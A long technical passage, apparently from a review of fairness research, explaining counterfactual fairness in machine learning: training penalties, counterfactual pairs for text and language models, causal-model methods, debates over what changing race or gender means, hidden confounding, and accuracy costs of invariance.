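The wrong penalty can ruin a predictor that is already invariant. In the example where 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the within-label penalty is zero from the start, but the overall penalty reaches zero only when the model ignores the feature. In experiments on product reviews, Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong penalty could make predictions more sensitive to changes in the text.

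Even the matching penalty may remove too much. The derivation assumes that nothing else connects X₀ to A, but Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share a common cause. For example, parents' race influences both their child's race and the wealth the child inherits. Intervening on the child's race alone would leave the inheritance unchanged, so an invariant predictor could use it, but penalizing dependence between f(X) and A would discourage this. Kusner and colleagues would respond that the protected attributes were chosen wrongly, because they should include the race of a person's parents if they include the person's own.

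### Why passing the test does not prove invariance

If the graph is right, every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies the condition, but a predictor that satisfies it may still change its answer for many people if A changes. Fawkes and Evans show this by sorting people into four types, according to the prediction each would receive under each value of A. Suppose a model accepts 40% of women and 40% of men, and both groups contain the same mix of types. All three mixtures below fit those figures.

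| Type of person | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as a woman or a man | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Accepted only as a woman | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Accepted only as a man | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Rejected as a woman or a man | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share whose prediction flips | 0% | 40% | 80% |

No amount of data on A and Ŷ can distinguish these mixtures. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the share of predictions that flip can be anything from 0% to 100%, and the test with two versions is the extreme case. An acceptance rate of 5% limits the share to 10%, but this limit comes from the rate itself, not from the rate being equal across groups. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions can by itself bound the probability of a flip.

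Unequal acceptance rates can be more informative. If the groups contain the same mix of types and the model accepts 60% of men and 30% of women, then at least 30% of people would be accepted as men but rejected as women. The assumption of equal mixes fails when the gap arises because where the employer advertised drew different types of men and women. The gap can then exist even if changing any applicant's gender would leave their prediction the same.

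*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two measures that count flips directly. The positive switch rate is the share of rejected people whom the model would accept if their attribute were different, and the negative switch rate is the share of accepted people whom it would reject. The rates are 33% and 50% in Mixture 2, and both are 100% in the test with two versions. To calculate them, the analyst has to generate counterfactual inputs from a causal model.

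Veitch and colleagues give two more reasons why the condition can hold without invariance. The training data may lack some values of the attribute, and the graph may omit a common cause of A and X. With such a common cause, an unrelated association can offset a real effect. For example, a model might lower every woman's score by five points, while the women in the data had better schooling that raised their scores by the same amount. Men's and women's scores would then have the same distribution, even though each woman would have scored higher as a man.

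Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, are more optimistic about testing. They identify settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity (when there is measurement error), equalized odds (when selection is on the label) or calibration (when selection is on the predictors). Equal rates alone don't rule out cancellations such as those in Mixtures 2 and 3, so these equivalences must rest on assumptions that do.

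Fawkes and Evans also found that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is exactly invariant only if it uses no input that A affects. If A affects every input, the only invariant predictors give everyone the same answer. The rule about odd and even numbers is one of the rare exceptions, and it would fail if A occasionally changed whether X was odd. However, "almost all" refers to models drawn at random, and a predictor counts as failing even if A changes only one prediction in a million. The result therefore doesn't rule out a useful predictor that comes close to invariance. It also doesn't cover continuous models, such as the insurance example, where subtracting αA from car colour recovers aggression exactly.

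Distributional invariance is easier to establish. Fawkes and Evans proved that it is equivalent to an independence condition if the analyst has measured a *valid adjustment set*. These variables account for every non-causal association between the attribute and the prediction, and include none through which the attribute affects the prediction. Ordinary data can then support the claim that groups would receive the same distribution of predictions, but still can't show that individuals would receive the same prediction.

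### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer who has both versions of an input can penalise the difference between their predictions directly. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, did this for a model that detects toxic comments. An ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their method, *counterfactual logit pairing*, creates a second version x′ of each comment x by swapping words that name groups, and minimises

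task loss + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|.

The logit g(x) is the model's score before conversion to a probability, and equals the logarithm of the odds. The logits for the two sentences are about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair contributes 7.8 to the average. Training uses one randomly chosen swap per comment each time to save computation. The penalty is zero only when the model gives both versions of each comment the same logit, so flips in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

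Garg and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. *Blindness* replaces every identity word with the same special token. This guarantees equal predictions when only an identity word is swapped, but not for pairs such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which also differ in a second word. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds the swapped comments to the training data with their original labels. This encourages similar predictions for the original and swapped comments, but the loss doesn't measure the difference between those predictions.

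Neither passing the paired test nor satisfying equalized odds guarantees the other. If two identity words appear in completely different kinds of comment, a model can classify all the real comments correctly and all the swapped ones incorrectly, so it satisfies equalized odds but fails the paired test. Another model could give identical predictions for every pair but be accurate only in the contexts where one of the words usually appears, so it would pass the paired test but violate equalized odds.

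Some pairs should not receive the same prediction. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight", and forcing the two scores to be similar could leave the insult undetected. Garg and colleagues reasoned that such pairs are rarer among non-toxic comments, so they also trained a version that applies the penalty only to those comments.

The method also depends on the quality of the pairs. Garg and colleagues change words that refer to a group and do not claim to change anyone's identity. Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the college, hobbies and phrasing unchanged, even if those would have been different for an applicant of another gender. A model whose predictions do not change with the name may therefore still use other traces of gender. Veitch and colleagues accept that real pairs would avoid the gap between their condition and invariance, but add that such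 pairs are hard to obtain for many kinds of text.

Conversational language models raise a further problem because two answers can differ in wording but give the same advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white). They labelled each pair according to whether the answer should depend on the difference, and trained a model on the pairs where it should not. The training was reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model* scores the answers and the language model learns to give answers with higher scores. They tested four ways of linking the two prompts:

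- *Response matching* penalises differences in the probabilities of each next word.
- *Reward symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average.
- *Reward expectation matching* penalises a difference between the average scores of the answers to the two prompts.
- *Transformed reward expectation matching* also swaps the demographic words in the answers, so that it can score both sets of answers under the same prompt.

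The last method addresses bias in the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male. Language models that judged open-ended answers rated this method best. Response matching did well on tests with fixed options but worse on open-ended answers, where the model trained with it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text. All four methods slowed the growth of differences between the paired answers during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it. The starting model was unhelpful but close to invariant, partly because its earlier fine-tuning used only conversations that didn't refer to people.

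### Penalising dependence under a known graph

Where pairs are unavailable, a developer can try to find an independence condition that is sufficient for invariance and not merely necessary. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, propose such a condition for the distributional version. Let C be the observed facts about a person that the counterfactual takes into account, and S a valid adjustment set for the combined effect of A and C on Y. They proved that if

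Ŷ ⊥ (A, C) | S,

then the prediction is invariant in distribution among people with the same C. The proof requires a known graph and an assumption that the unobserved influences on each variable in C can be worked out uniquely from the variable and its causes.

Their method, Counterfactually Invariant Prediction (CIP), minimises

task loss + γ × HSCIC(Ŷ, (A, C) | S).

The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) is a kernel measure like MMD. At each value of S, it compares the joint distribution of Ŷ and (A, C) with the distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when Ŷ and (A, C) are independent given S. Unlike the simple form of MMD, it directly handles continuous attributes, such as age, and several attributes at once.

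In the fairness setting, the condition is very demanding because C contains all the other observed inputs, including those that A affects. A prediction that is a fixed function of A, C and S, but is independent of A and C given S, can depend only on S. When the penalty term is exactly zero, CIP therefore does much the same as discarding every input outside the adjustment set. Its practical advantage is at intermediate values of γ, where the developer can give up some invariance to gain accuracy. On census income data with gender and age as the attributes, when CIP's counterfactual variation was near zero, it was about as accurate as a model that used only inputs A did not affect.

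To choose γ, Quinzan and colleagues recommend training an unconstrained model, deciding how much accuracy to give up (five percentage points, for example), and then searching for the largest γ that stays within that limit. In synthetic data with known counterfactuals, predictions varied less when they changed A if HSCIC was lower. Nobody can check this in real data. In some of their tests, the penalty also made training between two and several hundred times slower. They found it hard to give convincing real examples in which all the assumptions hold, because one can usually imagine a confounder for any pair of variables that the graph leaves unconnected.

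### Representations built from a causal model

Kusner and colleagues point out that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect. They describe three levels of assumptions a developer can make to find such variables. The first level uses only observed variables. The second adds an unobserved cause, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates it from the data. The third specifies full equations with error terms and uses those errors as inputs.

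"Counterfactual Fairness" tests these methods by predicting first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. It treats race and sex as affecting both the entrance exam and earlier grades, so the first level leaves no inputs. At the third level, a model predicts each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, and the differences between the actual and predicted values become the inputs. This assumes that a student who scored 5 points above the prediction for their race and sex would still have scored 5 points above the prediction if their race or sex had been different. The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) was 0.918 with these differences and 0.929 with an estimate of each student's knowledge, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex.

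Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, instead combine each person with a generated "twin" who has the other attribute. For an attribute with two values, their method has three steps:

1. It infers the person's background factors u from the input x and attribute a.
2. It uses u and the causal model to calculate x′, the input that person would have had with the other attribute.
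3. It replaces x with the average (x + x′)/2, together with u.

The person and the twin have the same pair of inputs in the opposite order, so they get the same average, and any predictor trained on that average gives them the same prediction. In the insurance example, where X = αA + βU, a driver in group 0 has x = βu and x′ = α + βu. A driver in group 1 with the same aggression has these two values reversed, so both drivers have an average of α/2 + βu. Any other function that ignores the order of its inputs would also work. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same symmetry to produce ranges of likely outcomes that do not change with the attribute.

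If the causal model is exact, the average adds no information to u, because u already determines both x and x′. The average may still help a simple predictor or make up for a poor estimate of u. But a poor estimate also weakens the guarantee, since the person and the twin may then be assigned different values of u. Zuo and colleagues used neural networks to learn the causal models and measured the average difference between the predictions for each person and their twin. On census income data, with one type of causal model, this difference was 0.229 with ordinary training and 0.016 with their method, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.3%. On the law school data, with the same type of causal model, the difference was 0.134 with ordinary training, 0.108 with their method and 0.099 with simply penalising the difference between twins. The learned causal model also generated the twins used in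 these measurements, so the figures don't test whether that model is correct.

A developer can also correct the predictions of an existing model. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a student's gender and unobserved ability are independent, that both affect coursework, and that coursework affects future grades. It also assumes that the analyst can recover ability from coursework and gender. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability. Demographic parity over all students is not enough, because a bias against women at one level of ability could offset a bias against men at another.

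The correction ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability, then replaces it with the average of the two genders' predicted grades at that rank, weighted by group size. Suppose a woman's predicted grade of 60 is at the 70th percentile for women of her ability, and the 70th percentile for men of the same ability is 66. If the groups are equally large, she and a man at that rank both receive 63. Because ability is continuous, the method divides it into intervals. The guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The correction requires each student's gender, but not true grades or the original model's training data.

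This equivalence depends on treating other influences on coursework as noise. Generali Lince and colleagues give the example of a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework, and their counterfactual draws this influence again at random instead of keeping it fixed. If the version of the employer's test also counts as noise, the test is fair by this standard, because half of each gender would pass after a new coin toss. If the version stays fixed, the test is unfair to every applicant. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice has to come from the causal model. Kusner and colleagues point out that even experiments on every variable could not settle such a choice, because infinitely many sets of equations would fit the results.

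## Disputes over what a counterfactual about race or gender means

Suppose a firm trains a model to predict applicants' job performance, and an applicant called Anna lists a women's college on her résumé. To test whether the model would have given her the same score if she had been a man, the developer must decide whether to change the college. The developer could replace it with a mixed college or a men's college, since Anna might have gone to either as a man. The developer could also change only her first name. The model may score these versions differently, so the answer can depend on which one the developer picks.

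### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

If counterfactual fairness amounted to equal selection rates, nobody would need to make that choice. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it very nearly does. They assume that people's background factors U have the same distribution in every group. Any counterfactually fair predictor then satisfies demographic parity:

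Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a) = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | A = a′) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′).

Counterfactual fairness justifies replacing Ŷ(a) with Ŷ(a′) within group a. The assumption that U has the same distribution in both groups justifies moving from group a to group a′, because Ŷ(a′) depends only on U. The proof fails if the distribution of U differs between groups, as it does when a firm's advertising reaches more qualified men than women.

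For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They define each person's background factor as that predictor's output, and have a second predictor return this factor. The factor is independent of A, as their assumption requires, and changing A while holding the factor fixed does not change the second predictor's output.

With this construction, an analyst could approve the employer's two-version test just by calling "passing" a background factor. Half of each gender passes that test, but every applicant would have had the opposite result as the other gender. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the model.

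Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first proof in the simple case but rejects the second. Silva, who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, objects that Rosenblatt and Witter treat a number they constructed as if it were a real cause. His counterexample gives each person two potential scores, one as a woman and one as a man, both normally distributed. The predictor compares each person's actual score X with others of the same gender:

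Ŷ = (X − mean for that gender) / (standard deviation for that gender).

Men's and women's predictions then have the same distribution, but an individual's prediction could still change with their gender. If Anna's prediction is z, the prediction she would get as a man has a mean of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the scores people would get as a man and as a woman. If the firm accepts everyone who is above average for their gender, changing gender would reverse the decision for nobody when ρ = 1, for a third of applicants when ρ = 0.5 and for half when ρ = 0. It is impossible to estimate ρ from data, because each person has only one of the two scores.

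Silva adds that the common equation X = A + ε implicitly sets ρ to 1, because ε is the same whatever the person's gender. A linear predictor that uses X and satisfies demographic parity must then depend only on X − A, which is ε, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva is right that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only with an assumption of this kind.

Rosenblatt and Witter also recommend a simple correction that moves each person from a percentile within their own group to the same percentile of the whole population. They consider it an advantage that this preserves the original order within each group. It could be a disadvantage for Anna, because if the original model gives lower scores to people from women's colleges, she will stay below an equally able woman from a mixed college. Silva sees no reason to preserve an order that comes from a possibly unfair predictor.

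Anthis and Veitch take the causal graph as given and identify which group criterion matches it. They tested their results on census income data after adding an artificial protected attribute, A, and then one of three biases. Their counterfactually fair predictor averaged an ordinary model's predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, weighted by group size. The hiring examples in the table illustrate the three biases.

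| Source of bias | Hiring example | Matching criterion | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Managers overlook some of women's good work | Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | Performance and gender both affect whose records the firm keeps | Equalized odds | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
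| Selection on predictors | Résumé and gender both affect whose records the firm keeps | Calibration | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the gap for the matching criterion is close to zero. The theorems behind this pattern assume that the attribute has no common cause with the inputs or the label, that its association with the label is purely spurious, and that no causal effects cancel exactly (*faithfulness*).

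The faithfulness assumption excludes Silva's counterexample, which subtracts each gender's mean to cancel the effect of gender. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary model, but less so for one trained to satisfy a group criterion, because training rewards any cancellation that closes the gap between groups. Such a model could lower Anna's score for her college and raise other women's scores for their volunteering by just enough to make the groups match. The assumption is therefore hardest to defend when group-fairness tools are used to enforce counterfactual fairness, as Anthis and Veitch suggest.

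### Can gender change while everything else stays fixed?

All these arguments assume that an analyst can represent gender as a variable in a causal model and change it separately from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to the more competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal graph has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. To measure the direct effect, the analyst changes sex and holds the department fixed.

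Defining a counterfactual by intervening on a causal graph requires *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can alter one mechanism in the graph and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category does not work this way. They see the expectation that mathematics is for men as part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, not as a separate effect of a bodily trait. They call such relations *constitutive*. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms, for example, make up a water molecule but do not cause it.

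They draw an analogy with religion. One Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and being Catholic might not have the same effects.

A women's college is an especially clear case because gender is part of its definition. If the developer changes "Anna" to "Adam" and keeps the college, a reader may think the résumé contains a mistake. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a US Supreme Court case about a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost hers. Similarly, a developer could compare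 Anna with a man from a women's college or with a man from a men's college.

Race raises similar questions. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court classifies as high-risk, and ask what it would mean for him to be white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have had white parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. Anthis and Veitch do not try to resolve the question.

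Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of race. If races do not exist, a counterfactual has nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they doubt that anyone can vary it separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated. The step about social construction is the weakest, because they give little argument for it and Mossé and colleagues have since built a causal model that assumes race is socially constructed. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not reject counterfactuals altogether, but they want developers to state which theory of race they use, whom they consulted about it, and why they hold some facts fixed and not others.

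One reply is to change how others perceive a person's race or gender rather than the race or gender itself. Greiner and Rubin proposed this in 2011, and Kusner and colleagues defend counterfactual fairness in a similar way. Mossé and colleagues respond that the same problem arises for perceptions, because perceptions of gender are tied to perceptions of names and colleges. Someone who reads the name of Anna's college will perceive Anna as a woman whatever first name the résumé gives.

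Another reply is to change a single signal, such as a name. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Weinberger argued in 2022 that such a study is valid if a name signals race and is not part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues object that every other disputed feature, including the college, would also have to count as a mere signal, which would mean rejecting the theory of race behind the original objection. They add that a name can change how employers interpret the rest of a résumé.

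A developer can run a predictive model on Anna's résumé under her own name and again under a man's name. Any difference in score shows how the model responds to the name, regardless of what gender is. The dispute is over whether that difference measures the effect of gender, and whether a difference of zero would show that the model doesn't discriminate by gender.

Mossé and colleagues offer a more general answer, *causal abstraction*. If a bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one, it is correct to say both that it pecked because the object was red and that it pecked because the object was crimson. Nobody can change the colour from red to blue without changing the shade, but this is not a problem if colour and shade belong to separate models at different levels of detail. Gender can likewise summarise lower-level features such as appearance, name and social position. Changing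 someone's gender then means changing some of those features, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

The summary works as a cause if it is *causally consistent*, meaning that every lower-level change from one category to the other has roughly the same effect on the outcome. This condition is demanding because the effects can differ. Changing "Anna" to "Adam" might raise the score by 2 points, while replacing the women's college with a mixed one might raise it by 8. "The effect of gender" would then no longer be a single number, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each change. Mossé and colleagues make the same point about changing "Greg" to "Jamal" or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. They also warn that an altered résumé may describe very few real people, or none. Their framework removes the objection in principle, but they leave open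 whether race is consistent enough to count as a cause in practice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also separate two questions that "discrimination" can cover. The first is whether Anna would have scored higher as a man in society as it is. The second is whether she would have scored higher if society attached a different meaning to being a woman, so that employers did not look down on women's colleges. Counterfactual fairness addresses only the first question. They are more interested in social meanings, and propose diagrams of what makes up a category to help people reason about these meanings.

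Both sides want researchers to state their assumptions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models because they make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann share that aim, but want researchers to also state their assumptions about what race and gender are.

### Counting only some causal paths as unfair

A developer may decide that an attribute such as gender can legitimately affect a prediction through some causal paths but not others. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) developed versions of this idea, called *path-specific* fairness. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple method in which the predictor uses variables on fair paths unchanged, but uses only the part of variables on unfair paths that the attribute does not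 explain.

Suppose the firm rates applicants' colleges, and the ratings average 60 for women and 70 for men because the firm undervalues women's colleges. Women in the data have also taken fewer statistics courses. The developer considers the path from gender through college ratings unfair, but the path through statistics courses fair. If Anna's college is rated 65, the predictor receives her actual number of courses and +5, the difference between her college's rating and the average for women. A man whose college is rated 75 also gets +5, because his college's rating is 5 above the average for men.

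The recipe must change if statistics courses also affect the rating. In Silva's version, the analyst keeps Anna's actual courses and calculates the ratings she would get with them as a woman and as a man. The predictor may use both ratings. Silva says the idea is simple but hard to put into practice, and recommends calculating a range of possible answers where the data do not determine a single one.

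A path-specific predictor need not satisfy demographic parity. In the example, it will tend to score women lower because they have taken fewer statistics courses. Whether Berkeley discriminated against women likewise depends on whether the path through choice of department is fair, which cannot be determined from any data.

Path-specific fairness addresses the complaint that counterfactual fairness removes too much information, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Separating the paths requires modularity, the assumption they reject. They would also question whether the path through statistics courses is fair, since the idea that mathematical subjects are for men is one of the social meanings they want to change.

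### How hidden causes can change the verdict

Even a developer who has settled these questions may have the wrong graph. Kilbertus and colleagues measured how much this could matter in the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. Their graph has arrows from race to earlier grades, from race to the entrance exam, and from grades to the exam. It assumes that grades and exam scores have no hidden common cause, such as private tutoring. The analysis has four steps:

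1. Fit the assumed graph, and train a predictor on the parts of students' grades and exam scores that it leaves unexplained (the residuals).
2. Fit a second model to the same data, in which the two residuals have a chosen correlation p.
3. Use the second model to calculate the grades and exam score each student would have had with a different race.
4. Put those values through the original predictor, and average the squared change in its predictions.

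The average is zero if the original graph is right. As the correlation p moved away from zero, unfairness rose noticeably up to about 0.1, only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise came from a small error in the form of the model and the last from numerical instability.

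They repeated the analysis on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. With three residuals, some combinations of correlations are mathematically impossible, so they used an optimiser to search for the worst case. The pattern was similar, with an early rise, a plateau and a small increase at the end.

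In both datasets, two ordinary models had higher unfairness scores than the fair predictor at every correlation tested. But Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions changed with race, so the comparison doesn't show that the fair predictor would still be fairer if its graph were wrong.

The plateau is also less reassuring than it looks, because a hidden cause of this kind does no harm at all in a purely linear model. Write G for grades and L for the exam score:

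G = aA + u and L = bA + cG + v.

If u and v are correlated, then v = ku + w, where w is unrelated to u. Substituting u = G − aA gives

L = (b − ka)A + (c + k)G + w.

A regression gets the coefficients wrong, but its residuals are u and w, which don't change with race, so a predictor that uses them is still counterfactually fair. Kilbertus and colleagues allowed curved relationships, for which this need not hold, but their test may still be mild.

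A hidden link between the attribute and the other inputs can do more damage, but their analysis did not vary such links. If the women in the data had better schooling, for example, that advantage could hide part of a real penalty for being a woman, and a developer who corrected only the visible gap would correct too little.

Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that when experts disagree about the causal graph, a predictor should be approximately fair under several causal models at once. Under each model, changing the attribute must change the prediction by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, Anna's college could change with her gender in one model and stay the same in another. This approach accounts for disagreements among the listed models, but not for a hidden cause that all of them omit.

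## What theory says about the cost in accuracy

Invariance restricts which predictors a developer may use, so on data like the training data, the best invariant predictor cannot be more accurate than the best predictor overall. Jones and colleagues formalised this limit in 2025. The size of the loss depends on the kind of invariance. Invariance can instead improve accuracy if the recorded labels are wrong or if the data change after training.

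### The error floor for demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity forces a minimum number of errors when base rates differ. For one group, let p be the base rate, s the share the model accepts, and e the error rate. Accepting an unqualified person pushes s above p, and rejecting a qualified person pushes it below, so

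s − p = (share wrongly accepted) − (share wrongly rejected).

The error rate e is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |s − p|. Demographic parity gives both groups the same s, and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |s − p₀| + |s − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

Parikh and colleagues trace the same bound to McNamara, Ong and Williamson's *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019), among other work.

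If the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%, their error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. The choice of s determines how the errors are divided between the two groups.

| Share accepted in both groups | Lowest error rate, Group 1 (60% qualified) | Lowest error rate, Group 2 (30% qualified) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30 points |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
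| 70% | 10% | 40% | 50 points |

At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more, and all the errors can fall on one group. Overall accuracy can hide this. If Group 2 makes up a tenth of the applicants, accepting 60% of each group gives an overall error rate of 3%, while accepting 30% gives 27%. Training for low overall error therefore moves s towards the larger group's base rate and puts the errors on the smaller group. In this example, the errors are unqualified people who are accepted, which in lending means people are given loans they cannot repay. If the smaller group had the higher base rate, the errors would be qualified people who are turned away.

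Requiring only approximate parity lowers the floor by the size of the gap allowed. If acceptance rates may differ by 10 points, the error rates must still add up to at least 20 points. The floor rises as Z hides the group better. If nobody can guess the group from Z correctly more than 55% of the time (with the groups weighted equally), the parity gap is at most 10 points, so the floor is again 20 points.

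The floor applies to the sum of the error rates for men and women, including errors a model would make without invariance. In the census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, so the floor was about 20 points. An ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5 points, so the floor alone doesn't imply that parity would make the network less accurate. However, a strong adversarial penalty did raise the sum to 36 points.

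Zhao and Gordon also proved that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. Marginal invariance reduces the distance to zero, but the sum is always at least the difference in base rates, so the theorem cannot guarantee a difference below 30 points in the example. This is consistent with the table, where all 30 points of error can fall on one group.

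### When the recorded label is wrong

All these error rates compare predictions with the recorded label Y. Suppose that 60% of each group is actually qualified, but past managers recorded half of the qualified people in Group 2 as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 60% and 30%. A model that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies demographic parity, but its error rate in Group 2 is 30% when measured against the records. The base rates of actual qualification are equal, so the minimum error under demographic parity is zero when predictions are compared with actual qualification.

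A parity penalty doesn't necessarily lead to this model, because it requires accepting more people from Group 2 but doesn't specify which ones. If the managers overlooked qualified people at random, half of the qualified still have a positive label and none of the unqualified do, so a model can find the right people by accepting more from the top of its ranking. But if the managers overlooked everyone from certain colleges, the records give a model no way to tell the qualified people from those colleges apart from unqualified applicants.

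### What class-conditional invariance gives up

Class-conditional invariance does not itself force any minimum error, because a perfect prediction always equals the label and so cannot vary with group among people who share a label. Acceptance rates can still differ between groups when their base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about requiring equal overall error rates, which a perfect predictor also satisfies.

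Equalized odds may still reduce accuracy when prediction is imperfect. Suppose the best available model accepts 90% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in Group 1, but 80% and 20% in Group 2, where the inputs are less informative. If the developer cannot improve the predictions for Group 2, they must make those for Group 1 worse to satisfy equalized odds.

Class-conditional invariance also conflicts with calibration by group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in a given group with representation z has a positive label are

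[p / (1 − p)] × [probability of z when Y = 1] / [probability of z when Y = 0].

Class-conditional invariance makes the second factor the same in both groups, but the first still depends on the base rate. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the first factor is 1.5 in Group 1 and about 0.43 in Group 2. So the earlier predictor, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, was correct for about 86% of the people it accepted in Group 1 but only 63% in Group 2. No single score can be accurate for both groups unless the predictor also uses A.

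Class-conditional invariance can also remove differences between groups within a label. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. Suppose 60% of sick women and 20% of sick men have a severe form, but the label records only whether a patient is sick. Class-conditional invariance gives sick women and sick men the same distribution of Z, so any predictor of severity based on Z must label the same share of each as severe. Its error rates for the two groups must then add up to at least 40 percentage points, by the same argument that gives the error floor. A doctor who used Z to decide whom to treat first would misjudge many patients, even if Z identified perfectly who was sick.

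### The cost of counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness constrains the prediction for each person, so the accuracy lost depends on how much the attribute affects that person's expected outcome. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculated this loss assuming that the background factors U are independent of the attribute A, and that X and U determine each other exactly within each group. Each person then has exactly one counterfactual input, and a fair predictor must give the same prediction for it as for the actual input.

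Suppose a firm predicts employees' performance ratings, and half its employees are women. For people with a particular set of background factors, the best prediction is 64 for a man and 60 for a woman. A fair predictor has to give both the same number, and 62 minimises the average squared error. This is 2 points from each of the best predictions, so fairness adds 2² = 4 to the average squared error.

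In general, the best fair prediction is the average of the two best predictions, weighted by group size. If q is the share of women, the added squared error is

q(1 − q) × average of (best prediction as a woman − best prediction as a man)²,

where the average is over U. If only 10% of employees were women, the fair prediction in the example would be 63.6. Fairness would add about 13 to the squared error for women but only 0.16 for men, so once again the smaller group would bear most of the cost.

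For a yes-or-no outcome, counterfactual invariance increases log loss by the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U), which is the information the attribute provides about the label once the background factors are known. The increase is zero in the insurance example, because aggression alone determines accidents. The analysis doesn't cover the example in which an employer's advertising reached more qualified men than women, because the background factors there differ between men and women. In that example, a perfect prediction is counterfactually invariant, so invariance doesn't reduce accuracy, while demographic parity adds at least 30 percentage points of error.

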